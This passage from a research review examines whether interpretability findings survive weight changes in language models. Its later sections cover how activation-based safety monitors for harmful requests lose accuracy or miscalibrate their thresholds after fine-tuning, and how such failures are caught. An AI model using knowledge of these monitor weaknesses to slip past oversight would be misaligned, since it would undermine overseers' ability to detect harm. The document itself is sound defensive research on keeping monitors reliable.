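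A neuron could remain universal while changing what it responds to, so its continued universality is only indirect evidence of stability. Correlating each neuron's activations with its activations at earlier checkpoints would settle this. Universal neurons are also not typical. They form whatever the seed, so the data and architecture probably determine them more strongly than they do other neurons, and we would expect them to last longer.

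Ablating the universal neurons changed the models' predictions considerably. Nandan and colleagues also report that ablating all the other neurons, about 95% of the total, changed the predictions very little. This second result is surprising and needs replication before anyone concludes that the other neurons hardly matter.

### How a crosscoder follows a feature

A model may keep representing a concept even as the neurons that represent it change. Researchers look for concepts with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, ideally stands for one concept, such as plural nouns. Researchers could fit a separate dictionary to every checkpoint, but the features would be hard to match across checkpoints. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out* that training dictionaries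 with different seeds produces partly different features.

A crosscoder instead fits one dictionary to all the checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used this method on Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. In outline, for an input x and a checkpoint c:

fᵢ(x) = σ(sum over checkpoints c of eᵢᶜ · aᶜ(x) + bias)

rebuilt aᶜ(x) = sum over features i of fᵢ(x) dᵢᶜ + bias

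Here aᶜ(x) is the layer's activation vector, eᵢᶜ is a learned vector that detects feature i, and σ sets low values to zero. For each input, a feature has one strength fᵢ(x) shared by all checkpoints and a separate direction dᵢᶜ at each checkpoint. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt activations plus a penalty for using many features. If a feature is absent at some checkpoint, the penalty pushes dᵢᶜ towards zero there, so the length of dᵢᶜ indicates how strongly the feature is present.

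For example, if plural nouns activate neuron 1 at an early checkpoint and neuron 2 at a later one, a crosscoder can represent this as a single feature whose direction has rotated by 90 degrees. A study of individual neurons in the same network would report that a different neuron now responds to plural nouns.

### What the crosscoders found

Ge and colleagues used 32 checkpoints of each model. Most of the features that emerged during training began to form around step 1,000, and most were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. The 60% figure understates how persistent these features were, because the checkpoints are concentrated early in training and only 21 of them date from step 1,000 or later. A feature that appeared at step 1,000 has to be present at 20 of those 21 to exceed 60%.

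The directions were less stable. A typical feature's directions before and after step 1,000 were almost perpendicular. They then turned slowly, and at the end of training they still resembled those from just after step 1,000. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, where features emerged, died and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. It also identifies a scaffold of about 50 stable features that was largely fixed by the end of that first 1%.

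A feature can persist even if a behaviour comes to depend on it less. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found three features that respond to phrases between the subject and the verb, such as "near the desk". Each was the main contributor to subject-verb agreement at some point in training.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured such changes in Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. They estimated how much ablating each feature would affect agreement at three checkpoints, then calculated each checkpoint's share:

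share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / sum of |effects| at all three checkpoints

The Pythia-1B checkpoints were at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Accuracy on agreement was above 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed roughly level. Many of the 100 most important features mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but many others mattered almost exclusively at one of the two. A feature that detects prepositions had 99% of its effect at the last checkpoint.

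The formula uses absolute values, so it can overstate persistence. A feature that helps agreement at one checkpoint and harms it equally at another counts as equally important at both, although its role has reversed.

### Why a shared dictionary may favour persistence

A crosscoder gives a feature the same strength at every checkpoint where it is active. Suppose a feature responds to all plural nouns at an early checkpoint but only to plural subjects at a later one. The crosscoder can learn two separate features, or it can learn one compromise feature, with some error in the reconstructed activations. The compromise uses only one entry in the crosscoder's limited dictionary, but it makes the concept look unchanged between checkpoints.

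Ge and colleagues argue that a crosscoder is unlikely to merge unrelated features, because the features would activate on different inputs and make the reconstruction less accurate. They also argue that it is unlikely to split identical features, because that would waste space in the dictionary, although they did see some splitting among very active features. Both arguments are plausible, but neither covers features that are similar but not identical, which slow drift would produce.

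The penalty can also cause the opposite error. If a feature is present but weak at some checkpoint, shrinking its direction to almost nothing may reduce accuracy only slightly, and the feature then appears absent.

Fitting a crosscoder to separate training runs would provide a baseline for measuring persistence within a run. Features shared between runs can't have persisted from one to the other, so they would show how much apparent persistence comes from common training data and from the method itself. If checkpoints from one run shared a higher proportion of features than separate runs do, that would be evidence of real continuity.

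### Turning a code without losing information

All the neurons in a layer can change while the information in the layer stays the same. The simplest case is a rotation. Let h and h′ be the layer's activations for two inputs, and let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR is the identity matrix. Then

(Rh) · (Rh′) = hᵀRᵀRh′ = h · h′

The similarity between any two inputs, measured by this product, is unchanged. If a probe or a later layer reads the activations with weights w, rotating the weights too preserves the result:

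(Rw) · (Rh) = w · h

Suppose a layer has two neurons. A positive score means plural and a negative score means singular. The original reading weights are (1, −1), and the code then turns by about 53 degrees:

R = [0.6 −0.8; 0.8 0.6]

| | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for "keys" | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Activations for "key" | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) |
| Similarity of "keys" and "key" | 0 | 0 |
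| Scores with the old weights (1, −1) | 5 and −5 | −1 and −7 |
| Scores with the turned weights (1.4, 0.2) | – | 5 and −5 |

Before the turn, neuron 1 responds only to "keys" and neuron 2 only to "key". Afterwards, both neurons respond to both words, and neuron 1 contributes 4.2 of the total score of 5 for "keys" and −5.6 of the total score of −5 for "key". The claim that neuron 2 detects singular nouns is now wrong, though the layer still represents the difference between singular and plural as clearly as before.

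Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*, point out that this invariance allows single neurons to be completely reorganised without affecting behaviour. Similarity matrices, which list the similarities between all pairs of inputs, therefore cannot detect such drift. They are also not enough to predict how performance changes during learning, because that depends on the gradients and the outputs as well.

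Real networks cannot rotate their representations freely in every layer. A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, so a layer of ReLU neurons could not produce the −4 in the table's rotation. The residual stream can rotate more freely because it doesn't apply a function like ReLU to each coordinate separately, but all the weights that write to it or read from it would have to change together.

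*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) found signs of this restriction in separately trained image classifiers. A rotation aligned the layers of two networks almost as well as an unrestricted linear transformation did. But individual neurons also matched to some extent, and randomly rotating one network's activations usually weakened the match. In one convolutional network, this random rotation lowered the best layer's score from 0.72 to 0.58. Vision transformers showed no comparable preference for particular axes, which suggests that their neurons may be less reliable units for comparing runs.

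### Refitted and fixed probes

The two-neuron example shows why a claim that information "stays readable" needs to say how the probe was trained. A refitted probe, trained again at every checkpoint, tests whether the information is still there in a linear form. A fixed probe, trained once and applied to later checkpoints, tests whether the original probe still works. After the turn, the refitted probe classifies both words correctly, while the fixed probe classifies "keys" as singular.

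A small correction can sometimes make a fixed probe work again. Here, the old weights work if the boundary between singular and plural moves from 0 to −4. However, the gap between the two scores has shrunk from 10 to 6, so noise would cause more errors. After a turn of 90 degrees, the gap would be zero and no boundary would work.

Most evidence of stable information in language models comes from probes fitted and tested on the same weights. He and colleagues fitted new probes at each of 32 checkpoints, and Ge and colleagues did the same when they checked that the length of a feature's direction indicates its strength. Wilam's near-perfect probes for Python constructs were also specific to each checkpoint. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) probes frozen models to test what they learned in pretraining. This method suits that question but cannot show how long a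 probe stays accurate as training continues. Fixed decoders did become less accurate in mouse brain recordings by Rule and colleagues and by Schoonover and colleagues.

A language model's output matrix, which converts the last layer's activations into scores for every token, is also a linear readout, and it keeps changing during training. He and colleagues swapped these matrices between checkpoints. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 scored "is" higher than "are" with its own matrix, but "are" scored higher with the matrix from the end of training. The activations were identical, so at step 1,000 they already contained information about the correct verb that the model's output did not reflect.

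A language model can therefore contain information before its behaviour shows it, and the final matrix can read at least some very early activations. The second result is encouraging for fixed readouts, but it concerns only the last layer and tests a late readout on early weights. Someone who maintains a probe needs to know whether an early readout works on later weights. Comparing fixed and refitted probes on the same later prompts would separate two possible causes of failure. If only the fixed probe gets worse, it is out of date, but if both get worse, the information has become harder to read or has disappeared.

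### Do the findings conflict?

The studies of change and persistence differ in what they followed and how they selected it.

| Study | Object measured | Distance between checkpoints | Selection rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilam | Individual neurons | 20,000 to 30,000 steps, late in training | Top 5% by response to a Python construct | 54% remain |
| Nandan and colleagues | Individual neurons | 100,000 steps | Close match in another training run (about 5%) | Over 80% remain universal |
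| Yao and colleagues | Neurons at the subject | Step 18,000 to step 143,000 | Smallest set with 50% necessity and sufficiency | 18 of 21 remain |
| Yao and colleagues | Attention heads in Pythia-1B | Step 2,000 to step 143,000 | Highest score for agreement | A different head leads |
| Tigges and colleagues | Kinds of attention head | Successive checkpoints after the circuit formed | Passes a test of function at that checkpoint | The same kinds explain most of each step |
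| Aljaafari and colleagues | Heads and whole MLP blocks | Successive sampled checkpoints | Top 20 by attribution | At least 15 of 20 shared, for seven roles by step 5,000 |
| Ge and colleagues | Crosscoder features | 32 checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000 | Features that emerged during training | Most present at over 60% of checkpoints |
| Bayazit and colleagues | Crosscoder features in Pythia-1B | About 134,000 steps | Top 100 by effect on agreement | Many shared, many specific to one checkpoint |

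Most of these results are compatible. Individual heads can change while the kinds of head stay the same, and features can last while their directions rotate. The first two rows come closest to contradicting each other. Both studies follow individual neurons and select about 5% of them, yet in Nandan and colleagues' study far more of the selected neurons remain, even though its checkpoints are much further apart.

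Measurement noise explains some of the difference, since two measurements of the same checkpoint shared only 84% of Wilam's carriers. The selection rule probably matters more. A network could have a small core of neurons that almost any training run would produce, while most of its other neurons change. Researchers could test this in the Stanford models by selecting neurons for their response to common English constructions and comparing turnover between universal neurons and the rest. Until then, differences in model, data and learning rate remain possible explanations.

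### Wrong unit or loose description?

One reading of the table is that neurons are the wrong unit of analysis. The rotation example shows that neuron-level turnover can merely reflect how a layer encodes its information, and the crosscoder results suggest that many concepts outlast particular arrangements of neurons. Biderman and colleagues call for theories of what does not vary, which fits this reading.

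But some neurons last, including those that Yao and colleagues found at the subject. Larger units can also change, as Bayazit and colleagues found for features' contributions to agreement. An intervention still has to fit the current weights.

The opposite reading is that "the same algorithm" is too loose a claim to refute. If "move the subject's number to the verb" counts as the algorithm, nearly any successful circuit for agreement implements it. Yao and colleagues found that the leading head in Pythia-1B came to take the number from the preposition as well as from the subject. This change adds a step to the algorithm only if the description names the positions that supply the number.

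Tigges and colleagues' version is more precise than that, because the shares they measured could have fallen. But they set no minimum in advance, and they treated circuits with and without duplicate-token heads as broadly similar. The shares also measure how much of an effect passes through a kind of head, but not exactly what information it carries. S-inhibition heads could identify the repeated name by its position in the sentence or by the name itself. Tigges and colleagues selected only heads for which position mattered, but the balance between position and name could still shift during training without lowering the share.

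A falsifiable claim about the algorithm would specify what information each step carries, at which position, and how large its effect must be. Researchers could then use interchange interventions at every checkpoint to change the position signal and the name signal separately. If the answer depended on the position signal at one checkpoint and the name signal at another, the algorithm would have changed, even if the heads and accuracy stayed the same.

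## Experiments that apply an old localisation to changed weights

Some methods for modifying language models rely on a localisation result staying true while the weights change. In locate-then-update, a developer finds the components that carry a behaviour, freezes all the others, and trains only those components, to change that behaviour and leave the rest of the model alone. Developers use this approach for unlearning, which tries to remove a skill or a body of knowledge, and for knowledge editing, which replaces one stored fact with another.

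The approach assumes that the same components matter before and after training. If training would otherwise have moved the behaviour to different components, freezing those components hinders that move.

### How circuits move during fine-tuning

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested this assumption on Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B using supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of the desired answers. Each run had a target task, such as arithmetic. Most also had a second task, usually OpenBookQA science questions, on which the model had to keep giving its original answers. The researchers extracted circuits throughout ten passes over the data.

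Their components are weight matrices. Each attention head has a query, a key, a value and an output matrix, and each MLP block has two matrices. The effect of a connection is how much the model's output changes when an interchange intervention replaces what one component passes to another. From these effects they calculated two measures:

circuit distance = sum over all connections of |effect before − effect after|

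circuit stability = average rank correlation between the effects measured on two random subsets of the data

Circuit distance measures change in general, although Chen and colleagues describe it as migration. Suppose one connection's effect falls from 0.6 to 0.2 while another's rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The second connection has taken over from the first, and the circuit distance is 0.8, the sum of the two changes. If both effects had doubled instead, the distance would be 0.7, even though neither connection would have taken over from the other.

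Circuits moved in every task. The table shows results for Mistral-7B on three tasks where its initial accuracy was below 40%, and on three limited to 500 examples that it already answered correctly.

| Task | Accuracy before training | Change in accuracy (points) | Distance in attention (× 10⁻⁵) | Distance in MLPs (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | below 40% | +32.6 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| True-or-false expressions | below 40% | +39.5 | 1.35 | 1.11 |
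| Reflexive pronouns | below 40% | +29.7 | 1.89 | 0.98 |
| "He" or "she" | 100% | −2.7 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 100% | −6.9 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Ambiguous references | 100% | −5.9 | 1.06 | 0.82 |

On the mastered tasks, the attention circuits moved about 60% as far on average as they did on the unmastered ones, and the MLP circuits moved almost 90% as far. These three rows come closest to representational drift, but accuracy fell by several points, so some of the movement may be due to forgetting.

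Attention usually changed more than the MLPs, though not for the choice between "he" and "she". The comparison is also uneven, because an MLP matrix covers a whole layer and has about a hundred times as many weights as the query matrix of one head. Measuring the MLP matrix as a single unit can therefore miss changes among its neurons, as measuring whole layers did in OLMoE. Circuit distance is also a sum, so the far more numerous attention connections may produce a larger total even if each changes little.

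Measurement error is another concern because Chen and colleagues don't report a noise floor. They report that attention effects were less repeatable than MLP effects, which could by itself make attention seem to move more. But another of their experiments suggests that error isn't the main cause. On indirect object identification, increasing the data from 500 to 100,000 examples raised the attention circuit's stability from 0.55 to 0.70 but barely reduced the distance, from 1.57 to 1.50.

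They also varied how many other tasks the model had to preserve while it learned induction. The attention distance was 1.43 with no other tasks and 1.85 with ten. Most of the movement happened without any other task in the training mix, though the increase is what one would expect if interference from other tasks moves circuits.

### Located components against random ones

The main experiment compared three ways of fine-tuning Mistral-7B. In the first, all components could change. In the second, only the 800 components in the target task's initial circuit could change, about a fifth of the total. In the third, only 800 randomly chosen components could change, with the same proportions of attention and MLP matrices as the circuit.

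Training only the located components gave better accuracy than training the whole model, but training random components worked about as well on arithmetic and four other tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from training fewer weights, which makes it easier to balance two tasks, and not from knowing where the behaviour was.

Chen and colleagues repeated the arithmetic experiment with between 500 and 4,000 trainable components. Final arithmetic accuracy ranged from 71% to 76% with located components and from 72% to 75% with random ones. They report that training the located components had an advantage at around 3,000 to 3,500 components, but that is nearly 80% of the model, so little localisation remains. The differences are also small and irregular.

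The results for the preserved task are hard to interpret. Accuracy on OpenBookQA was between 24% and 27% in all of these runs, whichever components the researchers trained. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and accuracy this close to chance can hardly show that a method protects the model's ability.

### Why knowledge tasks may look better

Other studies have reported that unlearning works much better when it targets located components rather than random ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that those studies mostly targeted factual knowledge, which depends heavily on MLPs. If MLP circuits change less than attention circuits, an old localisation of them stays useful for longer. To test this, they made a model unlearn either hazardous biological knowledge, measured by the WMDP-Bio benchmark, or induction, which depends mainly on attention heads. Forgetting is 100%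 minus accuracy on the unlearned task, and retention is accuracy on OpenBookQA.

| Unlearned task | Trained components | Forgetting | Retention | Distance in attention | Distance in MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 68.5% | 46.7% | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Biology | Random | 71.6% | 44.1% | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| Biology | Located | 73.6% | 45.7% | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Induction | All | 87.3% | 32.4% | 1.25 | 0.89 |
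| Induction | Random | 95.2% | 35.9% | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Induction | Located | 95.5% | 36.7% | 1.56 | 1.11 |

For biology, localisation beat random choice by 2.0 points in forgetting and 1.6 in retention. For induction, it did so by only 0.3 and 0.8 points. The pattern fits the explanation, but it rests on one task of each kind and differences of two points or less. During training on induction alone, without OpenBookQA, accuracy sometimes changed by more than 20 points between consecutive passes over the data, so differences this small may mean little.

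Chen and colleagues call the success of localisation on knowledge tasks an "illusion of effectiveness", which seems too harsh. If the method works because the relevant components stay where they were, the old localisation is still accurate and using it is reasonable. But it would be a mistake to expect the same result for skills that depend on attention.

### Is an old map the reason?

The located components may have done no better than random ones for reasons other than the circuit having moved. The original map may have been poor, or almost any 800 components may be able to learn arithmetic. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that even a correct map of where a model stores a fact may not show where the fact is easiest to edit. The layers where a causal method located a fact were a poor guide to which layers were best to edit. Both were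 measured on the same weights, so the result can't be explained by the map being out of date.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues does test whether it matters that a circuit was located in older weights. They fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic, located the circuit in the resulting weights, then returned to the original weights and trained only that circuit's components. Accuracy on both tasks was substantially better than with the original circuit. Both circuits were located by the same method, so the improvement must come from something about the later weights.

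Something other than the circuit's position could still explain the result. The later map comes from a run that had already learned arithmetic, so it may only identify the components that gradient descent changes most easily. A useful control would be to train the components whose weights moved furthest in the first run, whatever their role in the circuit. The result also covers only one task. In practice, nobody can use the later circuit to guide training, because finding it requires completing the training first.

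Chen and colleagues hope to predict the later circuit from gradients at the start. On arithmetic, a gradient-based method found circuits that moved less (a distance of 1.27) than those found by two other methods (1.42 and 1.55). But final accuracy was 73% with the gradient-based method and 71% and 74% with the other two, so less movement did not clearly produce a better model.

Freezing most of the network also changes how far circuits move. In both the located and the random condition, they moved further when only 800 components could change than when all of them could. A locate-then-update run therefore can't show how the circuit would have moved without the freezing. Fine-tuning also gives the model a new objective, so some of the movement comes from learning it. Intervening on the old list of carriers in the new weights, as Wilam did with carrier sets in OpenCoder, is a more direct test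 of whether the list is out of date.

### Circuits before and after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that answers requests. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits before and after this stage in models from three families, using prompts that contradict what the model learned in pretraining. For example, a prompt states that Lionel Messi plays basketball and then asks for his sport. Some attention heads ("context heads") promote the answer in the prompt, while others ("memory heads") promote the remembered one.

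| Model | Jaccard index of important heads | Top 50 connections in common | Follows the false statement, base model | Follows the false statement, tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 38 | 67.5% | 26.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.60 | 28 | 64.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.82 | 35 | 87.0% | 36.9% |

This is almost the reverse of representational drift, since the behaviour changed greatly while most of the important heads stayed the same. The change in behaviour was narrow, though. When a longer and more convincing passage made the same false claim, the tuned models followed it 88% to 99% of the time.

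Interventions support the list of heads. Suppressing the five most important context heads lowered the rate at which the base models followed the prompt by 31 points in Llama, 41 in Qwen and 83 in Gemma, while suppressing random heads from late layers had almost no effect. The tuned models showed a smaller drop, partly because they seldom followed the prompt even before suppression.

Connections overlap less, and their overlap varies more between families. Pandere and colleagues compared the overlap with chance but did not measure a noise floor, so it is hard to say how much of this comes from tuning. According to them, earlier work on other tasks found that fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for tracking objects, whereas for arithmetic the important components stayed the same but the connections between them shifted.

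Pandere and colleagues expect steering methods and probes from base models to "transfer directly" to the tuned versions. Their results make this plausible for interventions on the main heads, but they did not test it for probes, which depend on the direction of the activations as well as on which heads are active.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three models to refuse harmful requests. One method, training on chains of reasoning that justify the decision, produced a distinct way of computing refusals in all three models. A localisation of refusal found in a base model may therefore still hold after one kind of safety training but not after another.

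A change of training objective can alter circuits much more. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) examines two models before and after developers retrained them to fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. It compares the 1,000 most important connections in each version, using only problems that both versions solved. On a puzzle that requires planning a calculation, Qwen2.5-7B and its successor had a Jaccard index of 0.008, which means they shared about 16 connections. On completing a range of years, the index was 0.29, or about 450 shared connections. Some of the difference may arise because the two versions produce answers in different ways, but a list of connections from the first version still needs testing before it is applied to the second.

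### Probes that still rank prompts correctly

Researchers have tested the transfer of linear probes more directly than that of circuits. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. He then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model: the developer's instruction-tuned version and a reasoning model made by distillation (fine-tuning on text written by a stronger model). He also fitted new probes to each successor.

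The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one.

| Base model | Base model, original probe | Distilled, original probe | Distilled, refitted probe | Instruction-tuned, original probe | Instruction-tuned, refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 87.8% | 87.5% | 88.1% | 87.2% | 89.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.8% | 89.7% | 93.0% | 92.5% | 94.8% |
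| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.9% | 90.3% | 92.3% | 92.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.1% | 94.2% | 95.8% | 93.8% | 94.8% |

The old probes lost at most 1.1 points on the successors and often gained. Refitting still added 0.6 to 3.3 points, because the distinction was easier to read in the successors. Comparing with the base model alone would not have shown this gain. Transfer was similar on a second set of requests that Tsatsos had not used for training.

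These probes kept working although the direction from harmless to harmful requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. In the two-neuron example of a rotated code, a 53-degree turn ruined the probe. A smaller turn does less damage, and some of it may be in directions that the probe ignores. If rotation alone weakened the probe, a 30-degree turn would leave cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the classes. In the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than expected from their angles, so the size of the rotation was a poor guide to how well a probe transferred.

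*Getting the Parameters Right* (2026), a small study of tool use, also found good transfer between checkpoints. It trains probes to detect errors in the values that a model passes to software tools. A probe from one checkpoint had an AUROC of 98.2% on the next, compared with 98.6% in its own setting. Transfer to a different dataset was much worse, with AUROCs of 77.0% and 71.1% for two models.

### Probes that go stale

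Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, ran a broader test and got much less encouraging results. He trained probes at six layers in each of two models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and refusals, then applied them after twelve kinds of update. Some updates were quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Others used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

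| Update | Median change in AUROC (points) | Share of probes that lost at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three types | −0.2 to −0.6 | 0.8% to 3.3% |
| LoRA | −3.7 | 43.3% |
| QLoRA | −5.7 | 53.8% |

Probes for personal information lost at least 5 points in 57% of cases, compared with only 8% for refusal probes. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates had specifically changed how the model handles personal information, so the choice of updates probably explains some of that difference. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) confirms the contrast with quantisation but not the stability of refusal probes. On the refusal benchmark Duan used, standard probes for Qwen2.5-3B lost about 8 to 10 points after the model was fine-tuned to refuse.

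In Duan's study, newly trained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance across 42 cases. The information was still present in nearly all of them, but the old probes were reading it along the wrong direction.

Surprisingly, small LoRA updates did more damage than full instruction tuning or distillation. Tsatsos and Duan built their probes differently, which may be part of the reason. Tsatsos chose a good layer for each model and averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of the prompt, while Duan used six fixed layers and only the final token of a prompt in chat format. The model is about to start its answer at that token, so fine-tuning may change the activations there more than elsewhere. Running both kinds of probe on the same updates would test this explanation.

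Refitting does not always recover so much. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) studied checkpoints from an OLMo model that was learning to write code through reinforcement learning. They used probes to identify which task a prompt had assigned to which name. During training, the accuracy of a fixed probe fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while that of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell to 79.2%.

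Refitting therefore recovered about half of the loss. The rest suggests that the information had become harder to read, although another refitted probe in the same study showed no clear trend. The model's own accuracy on the harder version of the task also fell from 59% to 51%, so the loss was partly due to forgetting.

An old probe may be most likely to fail after the first stage of training that follows pretraining. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions across the training stages of two OLMo models. The directions in three successive post-trained versions were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Between the base model and these versions, the similarity was only 0.72 (an angle of about 44 degrees) in the smaller model and 0.83 (about 34 degrees) in the larger one.

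### A good ranking with a bad threshold

A monitor needs a threshold as well as a probe, and the threshold can fail while the AUROC stays the same. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, and a developer sets the threshold so that 1% of them trigger an alarm. If an update raises all scores by one standard deviation, the ranking of prompts does not change, but about 9% of harmless prompts now trigger an alarm.

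Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested frozen probes for harmful prompts on real updates, using 16 pairs of published models. They tested some pairs on two datasets, which gave 18 comparisons. No AUROC changed by more than 0.6 points, but the false alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in another.

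The worst case was the step from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version, where false alarms rose from 1.0% to 15.1%. Between two releases of the instruction-tuned Mistral model, false alarms almost disappeared, but the share of harmful prompts that the monitor caught fell from 74% to 37%. A developer who checked only the AUROC would have missed both problems.

The rate of false alarms changed mostly because the average and spread of scores on harmless prompts had shifted. From those two changes alone, Shire and Kim could predict the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 tests. In the nine comparisons where they tested it, resetting the threshold on harmless prompts was enough to restore the intended rate, without any new labels.

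Tsatsos's probes had the same weakness. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous in the base models, and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. A probe that transfers may still need recalibration before anyone can rely on its flags.

### Steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Steering vectors transfer partially. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes vectors that improve a model's mathematical reasoning. The researchers exchanged them between base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of the same model, and most exchanges helped. Borrowed vectors gave base models between 28% and 74% of the improvement they got from vectors trained on their own activations. A borrowed vector can therefore be useful, but a developer who relies on it alone may miss most of the possible gain.

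*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) reports better transfer for function vectors, which represent a task such as translating a word. The researchers extracted the vectors from instruction-tuned models and added them to the corresponding base models. In three of the base models, accuracy rose nearly to the level that the vectors produced in the tuned models. This experiment moved vectors from later weights to earlier ones. Its success does not guarantee that an old vector will work in later weights, because tuning may add features that the old vector cannot use.

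Tsatsos summarises two earlier studies of sparse autoencoders. Kissane and colleagues tested how well a dictionary of features from the base version of Mistral-7B could reconstruct the activations of the chat version. Tsatsos reports that the old dictionary preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary fitted to the chat model, but that for the first Gemma 2B model the old dictionary reconstructed the activations poorly. Galichin and colleagues later found that old dictionaries were 7% to 8% worse at reconstruction in three model families. The features remained relevant but responded to different inputs.

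That last finding matters for anyone who uses the features' labels, because good reconstruction is not enough to show that the old labels are still correct. A dictionary can reconstruct the new activations well even if a feature named "legal language" now responds to something broader. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies existing dictionaries to Gemma models before and after fine-tuning. It likewise finds that the activations as a whole stay closely aligned while some individual features switch on or off.

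Two other methods adapt the dictionary to avoid this problem. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024), researchers retuned dictionaries at each pretraining checkpoint. Feature directions kept changing after the features had acquired a recognisable meaning, and settled only late in training. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) fitted one dictionary to 13 checkpoints of a small Qwen model as it learned mathematics from rewards. Only about ten features changed substantially, mostly in late layers, and about 86% of the total strengthening of features occurred in the first 50 steps.

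This suggests that reinforcement learning can leave most features intact. But the dictionary was fitted to activations from every checkpoint, so the experiment did not test how well an old dictionary works on new weights. Fitting a dictionary to the original model alone and applying it to the same 13 checkpoints would show how much of the apparent stability remains.

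## Re-checking and recalibrating a finding on a new checkpoint

An old probe or list of heads sometimes works on new weights and sometimes fails, and the only way to find out is to test it. The following procedure combines steps from several studies. Nobody has tested it as a whole, so its decision rules are sensible defaults rather than established standards.

1. Record the claim with everything needed to repeat the test: an identifier for the exact weights, the prompts, the code for the intervention, the threshold, the size of the effect and the noise floor.
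2. On the new weights, check that the model still shows the behaviour. Then intervene on the old components, on matched random sets and on freshly located components, using prompts that played no part in locating any of them.
3. Classify the finding as retained, moved or undecided, by a rule chosen in advance.
4. If the finding has moved, refit the components, then the direction, then the strength or threshold, because each depends on the one before.
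5. Test the refitted intervention on held-out inputs, including inputs that it should leave alone.
6. Schedule the next check according to the measured turnover.

The record should contain the result for each prompt as well as the averages, so that researchers can later compare the same prompts across checkpoints. They should also keep the old weights, or at least the old model's activations on a few hundred prompts, because some repairs require them.

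### Old, fresh and random components

Suppose a researcher has found five heads that carry subject-verb agreement at one checkpoint and wants to know whether they still do so in a later model. She ablates the old heads, five freshly located heads and many random sets of five, and measures how much each ablation lowers the log-probability of the correct verb. Then

share kept = (effect of old set − effect of random sets) / (effect of fresh set − effect of random sets)

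She decides in advance to call the finding retained if the whole 95% interval for this share is above 80%, and moved if the whole interval is below 80%. The finding is undecided if the interval includes 80% or if the fresh set does not clearly beat the random ones. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Later model | Old heads | Fresh heads | Random heads | Share kept (95% interval) | Verdict |
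|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 93% (85% to 101%) | Retained |
| B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 11% (2% to 20%) | Moved |
| C | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 67% (45% to 89%) | Undecided |
| D | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.05 | No useful estimate | Undecided |

In model A, the finding still holds even if the new list consists of five entirely different heads, because a network can contain several sets of heads that work.

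Models C and D are undecided for different reasons. For C, four times as many prompts would roughly halve the width of the interval. If the estimate stayed at 67%, the new interval would be 56% to 78%, and the finding would count as moved. More prompts may not help with D, because even the fresh heads hardly matter there. The search may have failed, the behaviour may now depend on more than five heads, or other heads may supply the same information when those heads are missing. Testing larger sets of heads and using interchange interventions would help distinguish these possibilities.

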